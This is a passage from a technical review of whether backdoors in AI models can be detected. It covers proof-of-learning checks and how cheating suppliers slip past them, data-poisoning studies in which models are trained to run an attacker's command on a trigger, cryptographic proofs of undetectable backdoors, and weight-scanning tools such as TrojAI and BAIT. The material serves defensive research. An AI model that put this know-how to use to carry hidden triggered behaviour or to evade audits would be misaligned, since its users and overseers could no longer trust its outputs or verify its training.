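If an attacker reverses the sign of a random fraction $s$ of the entries, their sizes stay the same but their average $\bar g$ is multiplied by $1-2s$, so $\eta$ is multiplied by $(1-2s)^2$. Reversing 10% of the entries therefore leaves $\eta$ at 64% of its original value. The verifier rejected a run only if its $\eta$ fell below 40% of the verifier's own, so detection was predicted to begin when between 14% and 18% of entries were reversed. The experimental results were consistent with this prediction. With 10% of entries reversed, checking $\eta$ detected no attacks on two of the three networks and 29% of attacks on the third. Re-execution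 detected all the attacks, because they had altered every step.

Fabricated runs were even harder to detect. The forger filled gaps in the record with slightly altered statistics from genuine training. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the detectors rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of these attackers adapted their methods to the check, and a supplier who did might evade it more often.

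A verifier can narrow the tolerance. *TAO* (2025) describes a system that compares individual operations, such as a single matrix multiplication, and sets a tolerance for each from worst-case rounding bounds and measured errors. This leaves a cheater much less room than one tolerance for a long stretch of training. A security guarantee would also require proof that no harmful change fits within these tolerances.

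### How little data a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a backdoor can come from a very small share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The backdoor was simple and made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

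The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The larger models had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this hardly weakened the backdoor.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the coding example. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Installing the backdoor took about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks.

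These numbers suggest that checks on the training record may miss small additions. The smallest undeclared addition that Choi and colleagues tested, about 25 million tokens, was nearly sixty times as large as these 420,000 tokens. The comparison is rough, because Souly and colleagues scattered their documents over a whole run and found in a related experiment that packing poisoned examples densely into batches made them less effective. Nobody seems to have tested whether re-execution would detect such a small addition.

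A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is also of little use to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In an experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

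In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agents respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. With a trigger that occurs naturally in the target organisation's file paths, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

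The attack grew stronger with model size, but poisoning 0.1% of the data took roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and they ran that experiment just once. So there is good evidence that a few hundred documents can plant a trivial behaviour and that a dangerous one can survive clean training, but nobody has yet shown a few hundred documents reliably planting a dangerous behaviour that survives.

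Both groups modelled an outsider who can only add text to the training data. A malicious supplier can do at least as well, because it can add the same text and also controls everything else. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that text outsiders post on public discussion pages can end up in training data collected from the web. If this happened, the supplier's record would be accurate, and no check of the record against the weights would find anything wrong.

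### What the designers concede

Choi and colleagues write that proof-of-training-data does not address small additions of data, and so "cannot yet detect copyright violations or spot inserted backdoors". In their list of possible uses for a training transcript, the auditor looks for backdoors in the code and data. Even a perfect version of the protocol would therefore only establish that the auditor was inspecting the right dataset, and somebody would still have to find any poisoned data in it.

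The protocol also cannot detect small edits to the weights, which are another way to insert a backdoor. If the verifier accepts any end point within a certain distance of its own, it cannot tell a deliberate edit within that distance from accumulated rounding error. Distance in weights is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because it adds up differences across the whole model, while a backdoor may depend on a few neurons.

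The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the training examples do not exist when the run begins. The random-seed defence therefore does not protect what may be the most important part of the coding model's training.

Choi and colleagues list two further concerns that they did not investigate. A cheater might combine several known attacks so that each hides the traces of another, or misreport the training run's settings to make a large change look small.

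### Three open problems in learning theory

Proving that a tightened version of proof-of-learning is secure would require answering open questions about how training works.

The verifier would need to know how much noise is normal at each step. Under mild mathematical assumptions, for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. But nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the current weights, the training settings, the hardware and the software. In practice, verifiers use a fixed tolerance, which can be far too loose for some steps.

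A verifier who re-runs only part of the training would also need a representative subset of the steps, meaning one that contains at least one invalid step whenever the full run does. The full set qualifies, but re-running it saves nothing. To find a smaller subset, the verifier would have to know which steps were necessary to reach the final weights, or which could not have come out as they did if an earlier step had been invalid. The verifier can't tell this from the size of a step, so there is no proof that the largest steps, which proof-of-learning checks, form a representative subset.

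Proof-of-learning assumes that knowing the final weights doesn't reduce the computation needed to construct a valid training path to them. In simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, every successful run ends there, so anyone can produce a valid path to somebody else's weights by training honestly. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and no theoretical result establishes whether a thief who holds the weights at one of them can find a shortcut to it. Experiments with image classifiers have failed to produce one, which is mildly reassuring.

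The company can ignore the question about shortcuts, since its supplier may be willing to use extra computation to add a backdoor. The other two questions still matter because the company needs both a tolerance and a way to choose segments. A secure statistical check may still be possible, but proving that it is secure would require a better understanding of optimisation.

### Can the checks be strengthened?

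Defenders of statistical checks can reply that nobody proposes to rely on a single test. Choi and colleagues combine several, which are stronger together than any one alone. For example, a trainer could hide an unusual weight change by leaving out declared examples to make room for undeclared ones, but their test for skipped data catches this. If five tests each miss a cheat half the time and their failures are independent, all five miss it only about 3% of the time.

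The tests' failures are not independent when the change is targeted, though. A handful of poisoned examples may be too few to show up in the loss, the weight changes or the memorisation scores, in which case all the tests miss the change. Adding tests also creates more false alarms. Twenty independent tests that each reject 1% of honest suppliers would together reject about 18%, so the verifier has to loosen each test, which makes cheating harder to detect.

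The verifier can also re-run suspicious segments instead of random ones. This helps a lot when cheating leaves a visible trace, such as when a forger joins two runs together. But the rule for deciding what looks suspicious is also a statistical test with its own tolerance, and a supplier who knows the rule can try to make the altered segment look ordinary. A guarantee would require a representative subset of segments, which nobody knows how to find.

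Checking every step would remove the sampling problem, and *PoTS* estimates that this would cost about 30% as much as training, which some customers might accept. But the check would still have a tolerance, and a small dose of poison might fall within it. The smallest dose in the experiments was 10% of a batch, whereas a poisoned document of the average length used by Souly and colleagues would make up about a third of 1% of a batch in the GPT-2 run. A single-step comparison on identical hardware might be precise enough to detect even that, but the experiments don't settle this, and they don't cover larger models, training from scratch or reinforcement learning.

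*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way for clients to audit fine-tuning by a provider, argues that secrecy helps the client, because an attacker has to act before knowing which parts of the computation the client will verify, or how many. The paper uses the same formula for random spot-checks as Nguyen and colleagues, and concludes that even modest effort achieves substantial detection rates. That is true when much of the computation has been falsified. But if the provider altered one block in a thousand and the client checks ten, the chance of detection is 1%, however well the client hides its choice.

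If the verifier draws the segments at random after the trainer has committed to the record, a security guarantee can hold even when the trainer knows everything about the procedure except the outcome of the draw. The draw has to wait until then. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the verifier reveals its draws one at a time during the run, the trainer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it safely. Keeping the test methods themselves secret, as Shavit suggests, may deter a supplier but cannot support a guarantee, and the protection lasts only until somebody leaks the methods or works them out.

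A weaker check is enough for deterrence, since the supplier only has to think cheating is not worth the risk. Small chances of detection also add up. A supplier who cheats on a hundred contracts, with a 1% chance of being caught each time, has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. This should discourage firms that have a reputation to lose and would cheat routinely to save money. It does much less to deter somebody who wants to get into one particular company's systems and needs to succeed only once.

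Deterrence also depends on being able to show that the supplier cheated. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, about 3% of honest runs of the image classifier failed the spot-check because of hardware noise. A supplier whose record fails can therefore blame the hardware, and the company would have to re-run the segment several times to check whether that is plausible.

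## The case from cryptography that some hidden changes cannot be detected

The backdoors described so far escape notice because they are small or rare. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that certain kinds of model can contain backdoors that a verifier could not catch even with more tests, a tighter tolerance or a better statistic. In most of these results, anyone who could tell the backdoored models from clean ones could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. In one result, backdoored and clean models differ so little that even unlimited computing power would barely help a verifier tell them apart.

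These proofs mostly concern a more flexible backdoor than a secret phrase. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any applicant's loan approved by changing a few digits in their details, and it can sell this service to applicants.

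### When two models count as indistinguishable

Comparing two files of weights would be pointless, since two honest runs also produce different weights. The definitions therefore compare two procedures, an honest one, $\text{Train}$, and a dishonest one, $\text{Backdoor}$. Both use random numbers, so each produces a different model every time. A test $A$ looks at one model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

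$$\Big|\Pr[A(\text{Backdoor})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{Train})=1]\Big|.$$

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. If half the models are backdoored, a test with advantage $a$ is right at most $(1+a)/2$ of the time.

The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, a number that measures the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than every inverse polynomial, such as $1/n$ or $1/n^2$. Undetectability is black-box or white-box depending on the test's access to the model.

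Statistical closeness drops the requirement that the test be efficient. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the probability densities of honest and backdoored models, their total variation distance is

$$d_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\int|\rho_1(x)-\rho_0(x)|\,dx,$$

which equals the largest advantage any test could have, however long it ran. At a distance of 0.03, the best possible detector would be right 51.5% of the time.

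This limits how complete and how sound a check can be at the same time. If its error rates are at most $\delta_1$ on honest models and $\delta_2$ on backdoored ones, its advantage is at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$. So if no test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, then

$$\delta_1+\delta_2\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

A company willing to turn away 1% of honest suppliers would catch at most $1\% + \varepsilon$ of dishonest ones. The same limit applies whether it looks at losses, activations, or the output of a classifier trained on thousands of backdoored models, because it would have to compute all of these from the model.

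### What testing alone cannot find

Nearly all of these proofs are reductions. They show that if a detector existed, it could be used to solve a problem that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the problem is hard, but so does almost all the cryptography in everyday use.

The broadest theorem from Goldwasser and colleagues is that, if one-way functions exist, every procedure for training a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) has a backdoored version that is black-box undetectable. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

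The proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The backdoored model gives different answers from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to see any difference. Ordinary inputs don't contain valid signatures, so the two models must also be equally accurate in practice.

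No strategy for choosing tests helps to find the cryptographic backdoor, which makes it harder to detect than a rare trigger phrase. A tester might guess a secret phrase, or notice that the model behaves oddly when a request comes close to it. The cryptographic backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that somebody who has watched it work on many inputs still can't make it work on a new one.

In *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on an MIT lecture, Choi and Wu (2026) point out that someone with the weights could inspect the part of the network that checks signatures, and so might discover that there is a backdoor. Yet Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even with the full weights, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This is a serious problem for trigger inversion, in which a defender searches for an input that would activate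 a suspected backdoor, because the model may still have a backdoor even if the search finds nothing.

### Cheating only on the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also have a white-box result for a much narrower class of models, random-features networks with a single hidden layer of cosine units. In a random-features network, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and keeps them fixed, and training adjusts only the last layer. They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in these networks that no efficient test can detect, even given all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers.

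An honest trainer draws the model's random weights from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. The dishonest trainer uses a distribution that looks the same from almost every angle, but whose points gather in thin parallel slices, called "Gaussian pancakes", along one secret direction. A check would have to detect the slices without knowing the direction. Earlier work had shown that anyone who could do this efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Researchers know no efficient method for this in high dimensions, even on a quantum computer.

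The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a very common type. It relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points planted in a large random graph.

Checks on the training record are poor at detecting this kind of cheating. Jia and colleagues' test for random starting weights is efficient, so it would do only negligibly better than guessing. Re-running the training from those weights would reproduce the record, because the trainer carries out every later step honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even a formal proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not rule out the backdoor, unless the client also made sure that the random numbers were genuine.

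They call the result a proof of concept. Practitioners normally start from random weights and train every layer, and nobody has shown that this backdoor would survive such training. The backdoor is also easy to steal, because the owner activates it by adding the same secret quantity to any input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the secret.

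In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report a more basic problem with the cosine construction, which they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing. An outsider without the key can efficiently produce manipulated inputs that work better than the owner's. The theorem is still correct and the tampering is still undetectable, but the tampering gives the owner no real advantage over anybody else.

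### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate their finished networks. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can make sense of the code. A firm might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

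The cryptographic argument assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation. With this kind of obfuscation, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, their obfuscated versions must be computationally indistinguishable. Cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve this under well-studied assumptions.

The proof can be explained using a third network, which contains a switch that no input can turn on. This network always gives the same answers as the honest network, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored network only in one stored value, which is random in the third network but only looks random in the backdoored one, where the trainer's key can turn the switch on. Telling these values apart would break a standard cryptographic tool. Anyone who could distinguish honest networks from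 backdoored ones could therefore break either the obfuscation or that tool.

The method also extends to language models. The trigger must then be hidden in ordinary text, so the result assumes that a message can be concealed in innocent-looking writing. Once activated, the model could behave like a different, malicious model. This theorem is the closest of the group to the case of the coding assistant.

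Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known obfuscators of this kind are far too inefficient for practical use. The comparison with an honest trainer who obfuscates also somewhat favours the attacker, because a company that had ordered an ordinary fine-tune of an open model could refuse an obfuscated network. That would exclude this backdoor without detecting it, though it wouldn't show that the supplier's next, readable model was clean.

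### A backdoor that unlimited computing power would miss

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa set out in July 2026 to find an undetectable backdoor in more natural networks, with any number of layers, that does give its owner an advantage. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is an $m\times n$ matrix $A$ of independent Gaussian random numbers. It compresses $n$ input values into a much smaller number $m$, and training never changes it.
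- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that nearby points stay near each other and distant points stay apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

Both constraints have precedents. Random compression is a standard way to shrink data because it approximately preserves distances, and some engineers deliberately limit how much layers can stretch distances to make networks more robust. But the second constraint excludes many ordinary networks. A classifier with ten categories usually has to reduce its last layer to ten numbers, which makes some distant points coincide.

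This backdoor makes two distant inputs give nearly the same output, whereas most backdoors make two similar inputs give different outputs. The owner has a secret vector $z$ with $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and for any input $x$ the network $M$ gives almost identical outputs on $x$ and $x+z$. In an image-matching system, for example, this could produce false matches or hide real differences.

The researchers measure how much the secret is worth by the backdoor's strength:

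$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{smallest output gap an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output gap between } x \text{ and } x+z}.$$

The outsider may pick any two different inputs. A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something that no outsider can do efficiently. The theorem is that every efficient training method satisfying the constraints has a backdoored version with

$$d_{\text{TV}}=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac mn}\right),\qquad \text{strength}=\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}\right),$$

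where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances, and the tildes hide logarithmic factors. Take a million inputs compressed to a thousand. Ignoring the hidden factors and constants, the distance is about 0.03, so a perfect detector would be right less than 52% of the time. The strength is about $10^{296}$ divided by $\beta$. The training data and all the weight updates follow the honest procedure, and only the random draw of the first layer differs.

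The two models are so close because honest networks have these secret vectors too. Let $N(A)$ be the number of vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s that $A$ sends almost to zero. The dishonest procedure produces each matrix with a probability proportional to the honest probability times $N(A)$, so it slightly favours matrices with many such vectors. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, though, nearly all random matrices have almost the same number of them, and the favouritism hardly matters. In symbols,

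$$d_{\text{TV}}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}},$$

and the ratio inside the logarithm approaches 1 as $N$ varies less. The dishonest trainer's advantage is that it knows one of these vectors. A scanner that looks for something wrong with the weights has almost nothing to find.

A reduction shows why outsiders can't find such a vector themselves. Suppose an efficient outsider found two inputs with nearly equal outputs. Since the later layers preserve distances, the first layer's outputs for the two inputs must also be nearly equal. Subtracting one input from the other then gives a whole-number vector that $A$ sends almost to zero, and finding such a vector is as hard as solving lattice problems in the worst case.

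Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also prove that the distance can't be much smaller than they claim. The sum of the squares of all the entries in the first layer tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored network. Computing this sum gives a verifier a quick test with an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, which cryptographers would not call negligible. The result is therefore stronger than computational indistinguishability because it covers tests with unlimited computing power, but weaker because it allows a larger advantage.

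The difference could matter to a regulator who receives many networks from the same supplier, each with its own backdoor. An advantage of 0.03 is useless to the company in the example, which has only one model, but the regulator could combine the evidence from all the networks. On a rough estimate, the regulator would need a few multiples of $n/m$ networks, or several thousand here, to become fairly confident that the supplier was cheating.

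In small experiments, the researchers trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 pixels to 256 values. A simple classifier using the network's output recognised about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints don't make a network useless. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they greyed the images to leave room for the alterations. At this size, however, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, so the theorem offers the attacker little protection. The researchers leave exact estimates of the distance to future work.

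They also tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted vector came more than a hundred million times closer to zero than the best vector that any of three search algorithms found, and a standard test for Gaussian data found no anomaly in the layer it was run on. These backdoors were stronger than the theorem allows for networks this small. The researchers concede that the backdoors can't be statistically undetectable but think it plausible that no efficient test would find them, though nobody has proved this.

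An honest trainer could use the same trick to settle ownership disputes. The trainer could plant a vector during training and reveal it later to prove they had trained the model, since nobody else could have found one.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A verifier who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still detect the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1.

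1. The attacker, who knows the defence, picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

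The defender can read the whole function. The random trigger also favours the defender, since a real supplier would choose its own. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could make the honest and backdoored cases symmetrical, and no defence would work.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The best achievable chance of winning is

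$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". So the defender wins reliably when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$. The winning method is to learn fresh copies of the function from small samples of its own answers, and see whether most of them agree with it on the input in question. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, most samples won't include any of them, and the copies will learn the honest behaviour. Rarity protects a backdoor against testing, but here it helps the defender.

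This method can take exponential time. It becomes efficient if functions in the class can be learned efficiently from examples, so every class that is easy to learn is also easy to defend. Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn, at least in an idealised model where programs have access to a shared random function.

Christiano and colleagues found a more natural case where defence is easier than learning by any known method. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf 30 questions deep, but a change that affects very few inputs has to involve a leaf at about that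 depth.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender for polynomial-size circuits can do noticeably better than guessing. This class of circuits covers essentially all efficient computations on inputs of a fixed length. The result holds even though the defender has the complete circuit and, in half the games, the input it receives is the trigger.

Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for all networks. The networks that training produces may well be easier to defend. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists even for circuits with very few layers.

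### If the hard problems turn out to be easy

AI systems have recently become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography, so it is reasonable to ask how secure these assumptions are. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, because those standards rest on different mathematics. Much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, depends on lattice problems like those behind the cosine construction of 2022 and the theorem of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa. The announcement therefore gives no reason to doubt those results.

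Particular cryptographic schemes can still fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July researchers used one of the company's models to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The black-box theorem would still hold if any one scheme were broken, because it needs only some one-way function to exist.

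If somebody found an efficient way to solve lattice problems, the proof for the cosine construction would fail, and an efficient detector might exist. The backdoor of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa would remain just as hard to detect, because the bound on total variation distance doesn't rely on any unproved assumption. But the owner's advantage would be in doubt, since outsiders might then be able to find vectors like $z$ too.

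### How far the theorems reach

These theorems show that, within the classes they cover, no learning-based check on the finished model can guarantee security. For the networks of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, checking the training record cannot guarantee it either if the record begins with random weights that the trainer drew privately. The trainer trains honestly after that draw, so the checkpoints, losses and gradients give the verifier no more evidence than the first layer did. A verifier can prevent this by having the trainer derive its random numbers from a public source. It may also be able to disable some backdoors without detecting them.

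The white-box theorems don't cover the language models that companies use today. Developers of these models train the early layers along with the rest, and they don't normally obfuscate the result. Nobody has shown that the later layers preserve distances in the way Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa require. In the coding example, the supplier starts from a public model, and the company has its own copy of that model, so the supplier doesn't draw the starting weights. The theorems establish that some backdoors are undetectable, but a supplier who plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data may leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would usually not meet their definition of undetectability.

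The black-box theorem is more relevant to the company. It is formally about classifiers, but the argument applies to any model that can check a signature and change its behaviour when the signature is valid. If the supplier offered the coding model only through a website, where the company could send requests but not see the weights, no amount of testing could rule out a backdoor of this kind.

The question is less settled when the company has the weights. No theorem rules out a scanner that finds every backdoor a supplier could plant in an ordinary language model, but nobody has proved that any scanner does this.

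## The case for scanning the finished weights

Most buyers never see a training run. They get the weights from a supplier or a public site, and the record of how the model was made is either missing or written by the party they distrust. People who favour scanning therefore look for the backdoor in the weights themselves. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say this is why TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concentrated on finished models when it began in 2020.

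Supporters of scanning also reply to the cryptographers that the white-box theorems concern specially built networks, while the backdoors that buyers are likely to meet come from ordinary training on poisoned data. Kaneko's theorem about poisoned labels is meant to support this distinction. The weights that make the coding model contact a strange host are in the file whether or not anybody types the trigger phrase, so a scanner might find the effect without knowing the phrase. Unlike questioning a model or sending AI agents to investigate it, scanning doesn't require anybody to decide what to ask.

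### Statistics on the weights

The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the classifier label any picture a stop sign, the stop-sign row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, so it accumulates positive weights. One TrojAI team used this to build a detector that adds up the weights in each row and applies a standard outlier test to the sums.

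Most scanners of this type compute many numbers from each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. They then train a classifier on these numbers, using models already labelled clean or backdoored. The simplest version gives the classifier the weights themselves. Because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, this version can sort each layer's weights by size to make models comparable.

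The usual measure of success is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For small digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For language models fine-tuned to answer questions, subtracting a reference model raised it from 0.90 to 0.97. The company in the coding example could also subtract a reference model, but it would still need labelled backdoored fine-tunes to train the classifier on.

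TrojAI tested such detectors under unusually strict conditions. Research teams packaged their detectors as software containers, and the US standards agency NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, using virtual machines with no network access. Nobody could study the test models by hand or adjust a detector while it ran. Over the programme, the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged in size from simple malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

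In one series of rounds, a detector based on weight statistics scored 0.99 on two sets of malware classifiers and on a set of game-playing agents, and 0.95 on language models. It scored only 0.75 on object detectors, which find and label things in a picture, and 0.72 on a third set of malware classifiers. The method that used the weights directly scored 0.52 on the object detectors, about the same as random guessing.

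Reese and colleagues found that these methods got worse as models grew. A large network doing a simple task has many weights it doesn't need, so training can spread a backdoor over thousands of tiny changes, none of which looks unusual next to normal variation. In a small network already working near its capacity, the same backdoor requires larger changes to fewer weights. A larger model also yields more features, so the classifier needs more labelled models to train on, and large models are expensive to produce. The first TrojAI round on large language models had only 12 models for training detectors. Comparisons across sizes are a little uncertain, because larger models often have a different architecture.

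### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion does better on large models, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. The scanner takes a set $X$ of clean inputs and an output $y$ that an attacker might want, and searches for one addition $t$ that produces this output on all of them:

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathcal L\big(M(x\oplus t),\,y\big).$$

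Here $M$ is the model, $x\oplus t$ is the input with the candidate trigger added, and the loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the model gives the answer $y$. For images, the scanner can start with a random patch and repeatedly adjust its pixels to lower the loss. If a small patch changes the model's answer on nearly every picture, the scanner flags the model. A scanner of this kind scored 0.93 on the object detectors for which the direct comparison of weights had failed.

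Text models are harder to scan because a scanner can't adjust a word slightly. PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words, because it seldom recovers the exact trigger. On 3,839 text classifiers, it achieved a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

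A text classifier has only a few possible outputs, so the scanner can try each as $y$. A language model has too many possible outputs to try them all, and the one the attacker chose is unknown. The same team's scanner for language models, BAIT, searches for that output and ignores the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence has also learned that each word of the sentence follows the previous one. BAIT therefore starts the model's answers to ordinary prompts with each token in the vocabulary in turn, and looks for a token after which the model continues with one particular sequence at suspiciously high confidence. BAIT won both of TrojAI's detection rounds on language models with a perfect score.

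That result is less impressive than it sounds. The first of these rounds had only 12 test models, and four teams got a perfect score on it. Testers then tried the four winning detectors on 12 backdoored models that NIST had left out because their triggers didn't work reliably enough. Some detectors did much worse on these, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. An unreliable backdoor could still suit a supplier whose customer will use the model thousands of times. (In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of test lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so this weakness isn't universal.)

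BAIT's method also requires a fixed output. The backdoor in the coding example would produce different code for each request, and perhaps only the name of the attacker's host would stay the same.

### Clean models that look backdoored

Scanners also flag clean models, sometimes because of real weaknesses that nobody planted. An image classifier trained on photos in which cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. A search for triggers will then find that adding a patch of grass changes the model's answer, much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" and note that an attacker could exploit them as well. Finding one is useful to a safety engineer, but it falsely implicates the supplier when a company is checking whether the supplier cheated.

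The testers had to make their clean models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, because otherwise a detector could have scored well by recognising badly trained models. A company scanning models from the internet can't assume the clean ones are as well trained.

Detectors also overfitted, learning peculiarities of the models they were developed on. Teams tuned their detectors heavily for each round, and a method that worked on images often needed substantial work before it was useful on text. Many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source dataset changed, but they were very sensitive to settings such as learning rates and the number of training passes. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the advantage was less reliable on models the testers had held back.

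In their last chapter, Reese and colleagues conclude that the programme produced useful tools but that nobody should deploy a model in a critical system without a separate risk assessment. They report that models are growing faster than defences are improving. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, so a company that finds one may have to discard the model. In their summary, they call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because newer triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. BAIT's perfect score doesn't contradict this, since the competition used fixed phrases and fixed outputs.

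### Getting the model to repeat its poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses this to find backdoor triggers. The researchers give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's request and let it continue. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and they reproduce these more precisely than clean examples.

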